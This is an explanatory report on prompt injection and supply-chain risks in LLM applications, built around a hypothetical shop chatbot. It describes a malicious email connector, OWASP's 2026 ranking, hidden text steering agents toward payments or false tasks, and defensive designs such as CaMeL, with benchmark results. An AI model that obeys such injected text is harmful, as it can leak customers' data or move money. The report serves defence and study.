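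The absence of tool poisoning is surprising, given how much researchers have written about it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues that found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of 1,899 servers. Kraishan's program could recognise only openly worded instructions, not disguised ones, and the two studies may have counted different things. Open tool poisoning is evidently very rare in the official registry, but the frequency of disguised poisoning is unknown.

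Servers that are live on the internet look less secure than the registry as a whole. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 of them in July 2026 and found that 91.8 percent didn't use OAuth, a standard way to let a program act for a user without giving it the user's password. Some of these may use another kind of login, or offer only public information that requires no login. But Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection.

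Kraishan's main finding is that, of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6 percent had changed their description or destination while keeping the same name and identifiers. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which are usually harmless. More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host. An application that had already installed one of them would start sending its data to the new host without any warning through the protocol. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so it can't show when those change.

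A developer who checks a connector only at installation may therefore end up using a version they never checked. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. A server's popularity is a poor substitute for checking it. The number of GitHub stars a server had was almost uncorrelated with the number of weaknesses found, although the most popular tenth did somewhat better than the rest.

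At least one connector became malicious after its release. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service but whose publisher had no connection with Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the publisher. If the camping shop had used that version to send order confirmations, the publisher would have received the customers' names and addresses.

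The connector's ordinary code leaked the email without anyone having to deceive the model. The assistant had correctly followed its user's request to send the email, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not have reduced the leak. Shops that had stayed on an earlier version were safe. Kraishan recommends that applications record a connector's host and a fingerprint of its code at installation, and alert the user if either changes. The shop must then review and install security fixes itself. Many connectors may never get fixes. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of the projects listed in six marketplaces as abandoned or of little value.

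Developers can also use fingerprints to check that a downloaded model is the file its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. Tampering is harder to find in a model than in a connector, where a developer can read the code and find the line that copies the emails. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way, and a tampered model may behave normally in every test the developer thinks to run.

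### Who has to fix a fault?

If the shop's connector has been copying emails, the shopkeeper can remove it, but only its publisher can repair it, and the customer can do neither. Contracts and laws divide the responsibility differently.

OpenAI's terms leave users with much of the responsibility for deciding which API providers to trust. Wei and colleagues quote its advice on custom GPTs: "Only use APIs if you trust the provider." OpenAI says it doesn't independently verify those providers' privacy and security practices. It can remove a GPT that breaks its rules, but Wu and colleagues point out that its controls for deleting data may not reach data that a GPT's Action has already sent to another company.

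ETSI, a European standards body, puts more of the burden on businesses. Its specification TS 104 223, published in April 2025 and since developed into a European Standard, sets out 13 security principles for AI systems. It distinguishes developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from system operators, who deploy it. Both must follow secure supply chain practices and retest any released model they intend to use. An operator that chooses a poorly documented component must justify the choice in writing. Developers must supply security updates where possible, and operators must pass them on to users. In the shop, the plugin company would probably count as a developer and the shopkeeper as an operator, though one business can be both. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

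The EU's AI Act is binding, but its heaviest duties depend on what a system is for. Under Article 25, a business that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties, including making the system resilient to manipulated data and inputs. An assistant that discusses lanterns isn't high-risk, but it generally would be if the shopkeeper adapted it to screen job applicants. The shopkeeper would then be the provider of a high-risk system without having built a model. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Developers therefore need to check which date applies.

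Fine-tuning alone rarely makes a business responsible for the model itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a business as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than fine-tuning on two years of customer chats would need.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whatever their purpose. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the Act's other requirements, including care in choosing third-party components, apply from 11 December 2027.

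A company that sells a downloadable chatbot plugin is probably a manufacturer under this Act. One that offers its chatbot only as an online service may not be, and a volunteer who publishes a free connector generally isn't. The reporting duty also begins only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence of an attack. Kaya and colleagues found the conversation history flaw in eight plugins, none of which showed forged messages in the site owner's dashboard. Attackers could therefore exploit such a flaw without the company ever having the evidence that would require it to report.

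## How often are these weaknesses exploited?

The public record of attacks on LLM applications is bound to be incomplete, because companies can report only the attacks they notice. OWASP nevertheless drew on that record when it revised its list of the ten main risks in August 2026. Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the list based on recorded incidents alone.

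### How OWASP made the list

Earlier editions were based entirely on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the result. The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639 (86 percent) had enough detail to sort.

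The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders kept the data's share low so that one unusual year couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of people. Invicti gives the old and new positions, and the examples here apply them to the camping shop:

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A review gets the assistant to issue a refund |
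| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The assistant reveals another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can issue refunds of any size |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | An email connector copies order confirmations |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants examples in the chats used for fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A script runs up the shop's bill |
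| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a safety feature for the lantern |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A customer extracts the system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search returns another company's documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The shop's page runs code from a reply |

Excessive agency rose three places, a change supported by both the vote and the incidents. Unbounded consumption rose four. Improper output handling fell furthest, but that doesn't mean the risk has shrunk. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, thinks it dropped because the risks above it became more urgent.

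The weighting alone doesn't obviously explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks, with a lower score being worse for security, prompt injection would have scored at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, sensitive information disclosure would have scored 2 and come first, because it was apparently second on both measures. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final position, so OWASP probably combined something other than ranks, and prompt injection must have had a large lead in the vote. Prompt injection's first place therefore reflects how much practitioners worry about it rather than how often it happens.

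Some of those practitioners have a commercial interest in the subject. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and when OWASP (2026) announced the list, it welcomed new sponsors including WitnessAI, which also sells AI security. These interests are a reason to check the vote against the incident data, though they don't make it dishonest.

The incident data doesn't count attacks either, so even a complete set of records wouldn't show how often people exploit LLM applications. A vulnerability database records flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has an entry although there is no evidence that a criminal ever used it. Misinformation ranked near the top on incidents, but a model can give a wrong answer without any attacker.

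### Why are there so few recorded injections?

OWASP says security teams fight prompt injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the low count understates the risk. Invicti, which sells application security software, goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

OWASP is probably partly right that heavy defence explains the low count. The best models resist most injections in fixed tests, and Microsoft has repaired several flaws in Copilot before any known attack. But the explanation would be hard to disprove with this data, because a high count would also have supported the first-place ranking. It also fits poorly with Wilson's own view, reported by ReversingLabs, that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

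Many applications have little defence. Most of the chatbot sites that Kaya and colleagues found gave retrieved text the same authority as the site owner's instructions. If defences were the main reason so few attacks are recorded, sites like these should produce many recorded attacks, unless nobody notices or reports them.

Several other explanations would produce the same low count. The invented figures below show how five quite different situations could each leave ten recorded cases:

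| Explanation | Attacks | Successful | Noticed | Made public | Recorded as prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Few attacks | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Unnoticed attacks | 100,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Private settlement | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| Classification by consequence | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 |

A public database contains only the last column. The number of successful attacks, which matters most to customers, differs by a factor of 100.

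To test OWASP's explanation that strong defences block attacks, researchers would need counts of blocked and successful attempts from companies with different levels of protection. If OWASP is right, attempts should be common everywhere, and successes should be concentrated in the least protected applications. Model providers and security companies probably have some of this data in their logs.

There may be few attacks because criminals have easier ways to make money. Researchers could measure how often attacks occur by running decoy shops with working chatbots and recording everything sent to them. Suppose they ran 1,000 decoys for a year and saw no attacks. If attacks arrive independently at an average of $\lambda$ per shop per year, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-1000\lambda}$, which drops below 5 percent once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.003. The researchers could then be fairly confident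 that similar shops suffer fewer than about three attacks a year per thousand shops. The estimate would be too low if attackers could recognise the decoys, or avoided shops with no real customers.

**Unnoticed attacks.** Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues checked didn't show owners the retrieved passages, so an owner could easily miss a malicious review. An auditor with complete logs could check a random sample of old conversations for replies or tool calls that followed instructions in outside text. Misinformation may rank so high on incidents partly because it is easier to notice, since the person who receives a wrong answer often discovers the error.

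A bank that refunds a customer misled by its AI assistant has little reason to disclose the case. Insurance claims and confidential reports to regulators would show how many such cases there are, even if only the totals were published.

An attack may begin with an injection and end as a data leak, and whoever reports it may record only the leak. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide for Taiwanese developers, describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten risks in rings. The outer ring contains the ways into a system, the middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre contains the final harms. Excessive agency is in the middle ring because it can let a successful injection cause a dangerous action instead of just a bad answer. A single attack can therefore involve three or four of the ten risks, and counting it under one label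 would miss the others.

This last explanation is the easiest to check because it needs no new incidents. OWASP could label a sample of its 6,639 records by both cause and consequence. If many of the incidents recorded as sensitive information disclosure began with an injection, much of the discrepancy would disappear. Some records may be too brief to reveal the cause, though, and relabelling can't recover attacks that nobody reported. More than one of the explanations is probably true, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

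### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals are trying to exploit these weaknesses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The text is good evidence that somebody wanted an agent to pay, but not that any agent did.

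In October, Barracuda, which sells email security, described a phishing email aimed at both an employee and the assistant that summarises her inbox. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the message looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It carried a password-protected attachment that would lead to malware or the theft of her login. If she overlooked the email, hidden text could make the assistant present it as urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details.

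Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the article reports no confirmed loss. But the invoice example shows how a loss could be missing from the statistics. If the employee changed the details and paid the attacker, her company and its bank would probably record an ordinary invoice fraud and might not think to check what the assistant had told her.

Attempts could also become common even if they rarely succeed, because a criminal who is already sending phishing emails can add hidden text with almost no extra effort or expense. If the assistant ignores the hidden text, the email may still fool the employee.

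*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Ready-made tools could let people carry out attacks they lack the skill to design. The development of these tools shows that criminals expect injection to be useful, but it is weaker evidence of actual attacks than a record of victims would be.

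A case from September had a different kind of target, LLM applications built for defence. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script containing text about nuclear weapons, meant to interfere with AI tools that help security analysts examine code. The text was supposed to protect the malware from discovery, presumably by making the analyst's model refuse to continue. Because an established hacking group tried this in a real operation, it is stronger evidence of attackers' interest than a laboratory test, but it doesn't show that the trick worked.

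Attackers also target the tools that agents use. In July, Palmer (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET had found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets for AI agents. These belong mainly under supply chain attacks, because a malicious toolset can do its damage through ordinary code without deceiving the model, as did the connector that secretly copied its users' emails. The rise in detections can also mean that ESET searched harder or that more people were publishing toolsets.

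Zscaler, Barracuda and ESET all sell security products. They are unlikely to invent hidden text that others could check, but their commercial interest may affect which findings they publish and how alarming they make them sound. A count of attempts is much more useful alongside the number of items searched, and the study of CVs at hireEZ is one of the few to report both. Its results imply that fewer than one CV in a thousand contained hidden instructions, although applicants had an obvious motive to include them. The study didn't measure how many candidates got an interview because of hidden instructions, and its rate can't be applied to shop reviews or emails.

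### Demonstrations, flaws and losses

Most public evidence about these weaknesses comes from researchers who attack LLM applications. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Such demonstrations can prove that an attack is possible, and they often lead to a repair. But their number depends on how many researchers are looking and which products interest them, so it doesn't measure how often criminals attack.

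A vulnerability record names a specific product and often the versions affected, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed. One entry may cover a connector with 20 users or an assistant with millions, and attackers may have used the flaw every day or never. Vulnerability databases also mostly cover products that many customers share. If a camping shop writes a careless refund tool for its own assistant, the flaw is unlikely to be recorded in one.

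Confirmed losses are the best evidence of harm, but they are the hardest to collect. Someone has to notice the loss, trace it to the assistant, establish that outside text caused the assistant's behaviour, and make the case public. Large, strange or embarrassing cases are more likely to be confirmed and published than a $30 refund. A collection of confirmed losses could therefore give a reasonable minimum number of cases but be a poor guide to what usually happens.

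No public dataset measures attacks per deployed application. That rate would be

$$\text{attack rate} = \frac{\text{number of attacks}}{\text{number of applications} \times \text{time}}$$

and both parts of the fraction are missing. Kaya and colleagues counted the sites with certain chatbot plugins, but nobody has published a count of attacks on those sites. OWASP has thousands of incident records but no count of the applications they came from. Dividing one number by the other would produce a figure with no meaning, since the records include flaws and accidents and cover many other kinds of software. Also missing are the share of attacks that succeed in ordinary use and the average loss when they do. An insurer would need both, as well as the attack rate, to price the risk for a shop.

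More lists of cases won't by themselves show how often these weaknesses are exploited. OWASP also publishes a round-up of exploits, and its first edition for 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April. A series like that can show which methods are new, but a longer list may only mean that its compilers found more cases.

The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act should give the authorities better numbers, and fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover give manufacturers a reason to comply. But Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems* that the law governs products, not how a business deploys an agent. If the camping shop connects a secure product to a payment account with no refund limit, and a malicious review then causes the agent to empty the account, the manufacturer may have no vulnerability to report.

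## Which designs limit the damage when a model is deceived?

A shopkeeper can limit the damage an attack could do without knowing how often attacks happen. OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre give the same basic advice. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now states that developers can't prevent prompt injection and should design systems assuming it will fool the model. David C suggests judging a design by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He argues that an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job if a business can't accept the remaining risk.

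That worst case depends on excessive agency. The camping shop's assistant would have too many functions if its order tool could also delete orders, too many permissions if its database login could read every customer's records, and too much autonomy if it issued refunds without review.

David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. If $P_i$ is the set of actions open to party $i$, a model that has read text from $n$ parties may then take only the actions in

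$$P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

Under this rule, an assistant that has read a stranger's review can't look up a customer's own order for her, because the stranger isn't allowed to see it. An assistant that does everything in one context would lose most of its uses, so a developer who wants to keep them has to divide the work between models that read different text.

### Lowering the chance of deception

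Marking and filtering outside text take less work than redesigning the application. Developers can mark the text as data, for instance with tags, or reword it before the model reads it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested such measures against injections written to resemble ordinary professional documents. Rewording worked better than a standard safety filter across three families of leading models, but results depended heavily on the model. A defence that halved attack success on Claude Haiku could have no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

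Filters check the model's input or output for attacks. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined three measures in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. They screened the user's message with rules and a trained classifier, labelled retrieved documents as having less authority than the developer's instructions, and checked the reply before the user received it. Together, the measures cut attack success from 71.4 to 11.3 percent, while the best single measure cut it only to 38.6 percent. The typical delay with all three was 61 milliseconds.

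The framework also wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of harmless inputs. A shop that receives 200 harmless customer messages a day would have nearly ten of them flagged. The tests used older models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. Attackers who adapt have also broken many defences that did well in their original tests.

Two filters can be equally secure but differ greatly in how much they interfere with an assistant's work. In a small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time without a defence and 7.5 percent of the time with either of two filters. The assistant could complete 90 percent of its tasks with one filter but only 40 percent with the other.

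Training a model to resist injections can also make it ignore text it should process, which is harder to notice. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measured whether models carried out instructions in their data, ignored that text, or processed it faithfully as data. With the SecAlign defence, Llama 3.1 8B carried out such instructions in 0.7 percent of cases, down from 49.1 percent, but it ignored the text in 26.1 percent, up from 7.7 percent. If a genuine review tells buyers not to leave the lantern charging overnight, a model that skips anything resembling a command might omit that warning from its summary.

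### Six patterns that restrict the application

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, and propose six patterns for applications with narrower jobs:

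| Pattern | What it forbids | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Requests the developer didn't foresee, and any task that involves interpreting a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model can't add or change tool calls after it starts reading outside text | Tasks where the next step depends on what the text contains |
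| Map-reduce | A model reads each document separately and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-form comparisons between documents |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads outside text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Tasks where the planner must see the text to decide what to do |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives, and can't revise it | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance |
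| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that respond to the user's exact wording |

Plan-then-execute prevents an attacker from changing which actions the model takes, but not what those actions contain. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to a manager. A malicious calendar entry can't make the assistant send a second email, but it can change the text of the one it sends.

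Map-reduce suits customer reviews because it limits how much each can affect the result. Suppose a model reads the lantern's reviews one at a time and returns $x_i = 1$ if review $i$ mentions flickering and 0 otherwise. Ordinary code then calculates the share

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

A malicious review can change $s$ by at most $1/n$, or about 8 percentage points with 12 reviews. An attacker could do the same by posting an ordinary false complaint, so they gain nothing from the injection. The shop has to choose the categories beforehand, though, and a complaint that fits none of them won't appear in the result.

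Context minimisation is the only pattern in the table aimed mainly at hostile users. If a customer tries to make the assistant insult the shop, the application can turn her message into a product search, delete the message, and have the model write its reply from the search results alone. The model then doesn't see any instruction that was left out of the search when it writes the reply.

### CaMeL, step by step

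Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed the dual-LLM and code-then-execute ideas into a working system called CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose the customer asks whether other buyers' lanterns flicker and requests a $10 refund. A simplified plan might be:

```
order   = find_order(customer)
reviews = find_reviews(order.product)
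count   = ask_reader("How many mention flickering?", reviews)
refund(order, 10)
show(count)
```

1. A planning model receives the customer's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. It never receives the order record or the reviews.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The interpreter gives the reviews to a separate reading model, which has no tools and returns its answer in a set format, here a number.
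4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions. If $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\text{sources}(z) = \text{sources}(x) \cup \text{sources}(y)$$

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

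A review containing a demand for a $500 refund reaches only the reading model, which can't issue refunds. At worst, it can make the count wrong. Even if the planning model wrote a program that took the refund amount from the reviews, the amount would carry the reviewers' tag, and a suitable policy would block the payment.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It therefore does not stop a customer who asks for $500 herself, and the shop still needs code that enforces the $30 limit. CaMeL also enforces only the policies somebody has written, so they must be correct and complete.

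### How well it works, and at what cost

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared CaMeL with an undefended agent and several other defences on 15 open models, 13 of them small. They used AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks, and ran 13,935 attacks on each system. These are some of the results:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Tokens per task |
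|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4 | 16.66 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8 | 4.85 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9 | 0.14 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1 | 0.00 | 17,100 |

Progent has the agent's own model write a list of permissions, which code then enforces even if the list is bad. CapLite, designed by Xu and colleagues, derives its rules from the tools' specifications instead. Its model must commit to every action before reading any tool results, and code allows an action only if the user's request stated who or what it affects. When the researchers let the model add actions after reading tool results, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

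Small models often can't write the programs that CaMeL needs. On one of the 15, 68 percent of runs ended without a working program. CaMeL lowers task completion less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One of the researchers also helped create CaMeL.

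Those tests ran without policies on the data passed to tools, so they leave out part of CaMeL's protection and much of the drop in task completion it causes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. A shop that needs policies to protect its payments should therefore expect task completion to fall by more than 13 points.

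Peters-Gill and colleagues' security results also show the limits of such tests, because a fixed set of attacks can no longer measure how much CaMeL adds to models that already resist nearly all of them. On an adapted version of AgentDojo, 36.1 percent of the attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4.1, and CaMeL reduced that to 0.5 percent. But without CaMeL, only 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. CaMeL's main advantage for such models is that its protection against unplanned actions doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, however inventive the attack is.

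*INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, found no clear reduction in successful attacks with its adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, so it doesn't refute the results on AgentDojo, but a developer can't assume that a home-made version of CaMeL gives the same protection as the original.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL doesn't stop a false claim in a review, such as an invented recall, from reaching the customer. The claim could also influence a decision the program leaves open. Suppose the program offers a refund if the reviews mention a recall and otherwise suggests new batteries. The reviewer can't add an action but can choose between these two, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. The shop can avoid this by taking recall information only from the manufacturer's notices.

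*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) mathematically analyses simplified versions of these systems. Separating the two models doesn't by itself keep private data from leaking, because the reading model may copy the data into a message that the plan then sends. Tagging each value stops that leak, but if the plan branches on the reading model's answer, an observer may still learn something private from which branch it takes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but the analysis doesn't cover that mode. Garby and colleagues also found flaws in CaMeL's tracking that could let secrets out.

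Connecting several protected agents creates a different vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on three connected agents. One read a database, the second coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. A command planted in the database then made the messaging agent email private data to an outsider. No attack succeeded once the researchers passed instructions and data between agents separately and had the interpreter reject any instruction that contained tool results.

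### ACE and RANDORI

CaMeL's planning model reads the descriptions of the installed tools, so a malicious connector could influence the plan before it runs. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by planning in two stages. It first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, using imaginary tools such as "find an order". It then matches these to installed tools, checks that the resulting plan sends data only where the rules allow, and runs each tool in isolation. ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of indirect injections.

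ACE protects better than CaMeL against connectors with false descriptions. It wouldn't have stopped the email connector that copied its users' messages, since a tool that sends email has to receive the email. ACE can also fail when no installed tool matches the imaginary one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system with a similar option and reports that failed matches were the main limit on its usefulness.

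Garby and colleagues' agent RANDORI has the best claim to be the strongest 2026 successor to CaMeL. It runs in a small programming language whose interpreter labels every value, and the researchers proved its central security property in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Put simply, for programs that always finish,

$$\Pr(T = t \mid u_1) = \Pr(T = t \mid u_2)$$

where $T$ is a result the system treats as trusted, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are any two versions of the untrusted data. An attacker who changes only the untrusted data can't change the likelihood of any trusted result.

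Applied strictly, this would prevent the agent from paying a bill, because the amount comes from an outside document. RANDORI therefore allows exceptions called endorsements, which the planning model sets in advance to mark a particular piece of outside data that the program may use in a sensitive action. RANDORI also tests and repairs the program in a simulated bank before running it on the real one, so real data can't influence the repairs.

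With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Turning endorsements off would have blocked those attacks, but it also reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 with one of the other models. The 48 runs cover only 16 tasks, all in banking, so the advantage over CaMeL may be smaller elsewhere.

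### Redesigning the shop's assistant

The camping shop doesn't need a general-purpose agent, and can get much of this protection without installing CaMeL. One model could read the customer's message and choose from a short list of actions, without ever receiving a review, a delivery note or a web page. A second, with no tools, could read the reviews one at a time and fill in a form for each. The shop's code would do the rest:

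| Function | After the redesign | How the shop limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about products | Survives | The index contains only pages that the shop's staff wrote or checked |
| Look up the customer's order | Survives | Code takes the order from her login and leaves out the delivery note |
| Refund up to $30 | Survives | Code checks the order, the amount and earlier refunds |
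| Report what buyers complain about | Survives in part | Code counts complaints in fixed categories |
| Refund more than $30 | Needs approval by staff | A person checks the claim and issues the refund |
| Change a delivery address | Needs approval by the customer | She confirms the new address on a page outside the chat |
| Summarise reviews in free text | Lost | The page displays the reviews themselves |
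| Search the web and act on the results | Lost | The assistant has no web tool |

The lantern customer would still learn how many buyers reported flickering, and could still get her $10. But she could not ask questions about the reviews that the shop hadn't anticipated, such as whether anyone had used the lantern in heavy rain. The shop could allow such questions by letting the second model write a free-text answer and displaying it without links or images, but a malicious review could then make the answer false.

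Under the redesign, a malicious review can no longer trigger a refund or reach anyone's address.

### When a person has to approve

Relying on human approval for every action is risky, even though a person can judge cases that code can't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can make a harmful action look innocent. Li and colleagues make a similar complaint about IsolateGPT, an earlier system that repeatedly asks users for permission during tasks with several steps. Both groups argue from experience and common sense and don't measure how often people approve an attack.

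How often a system asks the user for input depends on its design. CapLite asks only when an important detail, such as the recipient of a payment, is missing from the request. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 84 of 1,455 harmless runs, or about 6 percent, failed because nobody answered such a question. Users are more likely to read a question that appears in one task out of 17 than an approval request that appears with every tool call.

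The shop's code should write the approval message, taking the amount, the order and the receiving account directly from the action it is about to carry out. If the model writes the message, an injection can make a $500 refund look like a routine correction. Staff have to approve the larger refunds, since a customer's own confirmation wouldn't protect the shop.

### Logging and running costs

David C advises logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, which could mean everything the model receives and writes, and its tool calls. Failed calls are especially useful, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. If the shop's code rejects five refunds for the wrong amount within an hour, the shopkeeper can investigate before one gets through. Complete logs would also contain customers' addresses and conversations, so the shop has to restrict access to the logs and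 eventually delete them.

Stronger protection doesn't always cost more to run. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, 200 tasks would cost $5.60 with Xu and colleagues' undefended agent, $18.74 with CaMeL and $3.42 with CapLite. Much of CaMeL's cost came from small models rewriting faulty programs up to ten times, so a stronger model might need fewer tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues propose saving money by checking the whole plan before running it, which avoids paying for steps that lead up to a forbidden one.

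### Do strict designs remove what makes an assistant useful?

People use assistants partly for their ability to react to what they find, such as by reading a supplier's email, working out what the supplier needs and doing it. A system that fixes its actions beforehand can't do this, and such systems complete far fewer tasks in tests. When Girrens and Wang switched on the rules that control how data moves through their system, completion of AgentDojo's tasks fell from 53 to 29 percent, mainly because many ordinary tasks require an action to depend on outside information, which the rules forbid. Garby and colleagues quote another research team's conclusion that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

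This objection is strong for a general office assistant but much weaker for a shop's chatbot. AgentDojo includes tasks that tell the agent to follow instructions in a document, which a camping shop's chatbot doesn't need to do. A low score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether the redesigned assistant would satisfy customers. The shopkeeper could find out more by counting how many of a few hundred old conversations the new version could handle.

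There is little public evidence that companies have adopted the stricter designs in products. The results for CaMeL, ACE and RANDORI come from research systems in simulated settings, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reported in May that no method of separating instructions from data had been widely adopted. Simpler restrictions are easier to find in products. Microsoft blocked routes by which data could leave Copilot, and Eurostar hadn't connected its chatbot to its customer database.
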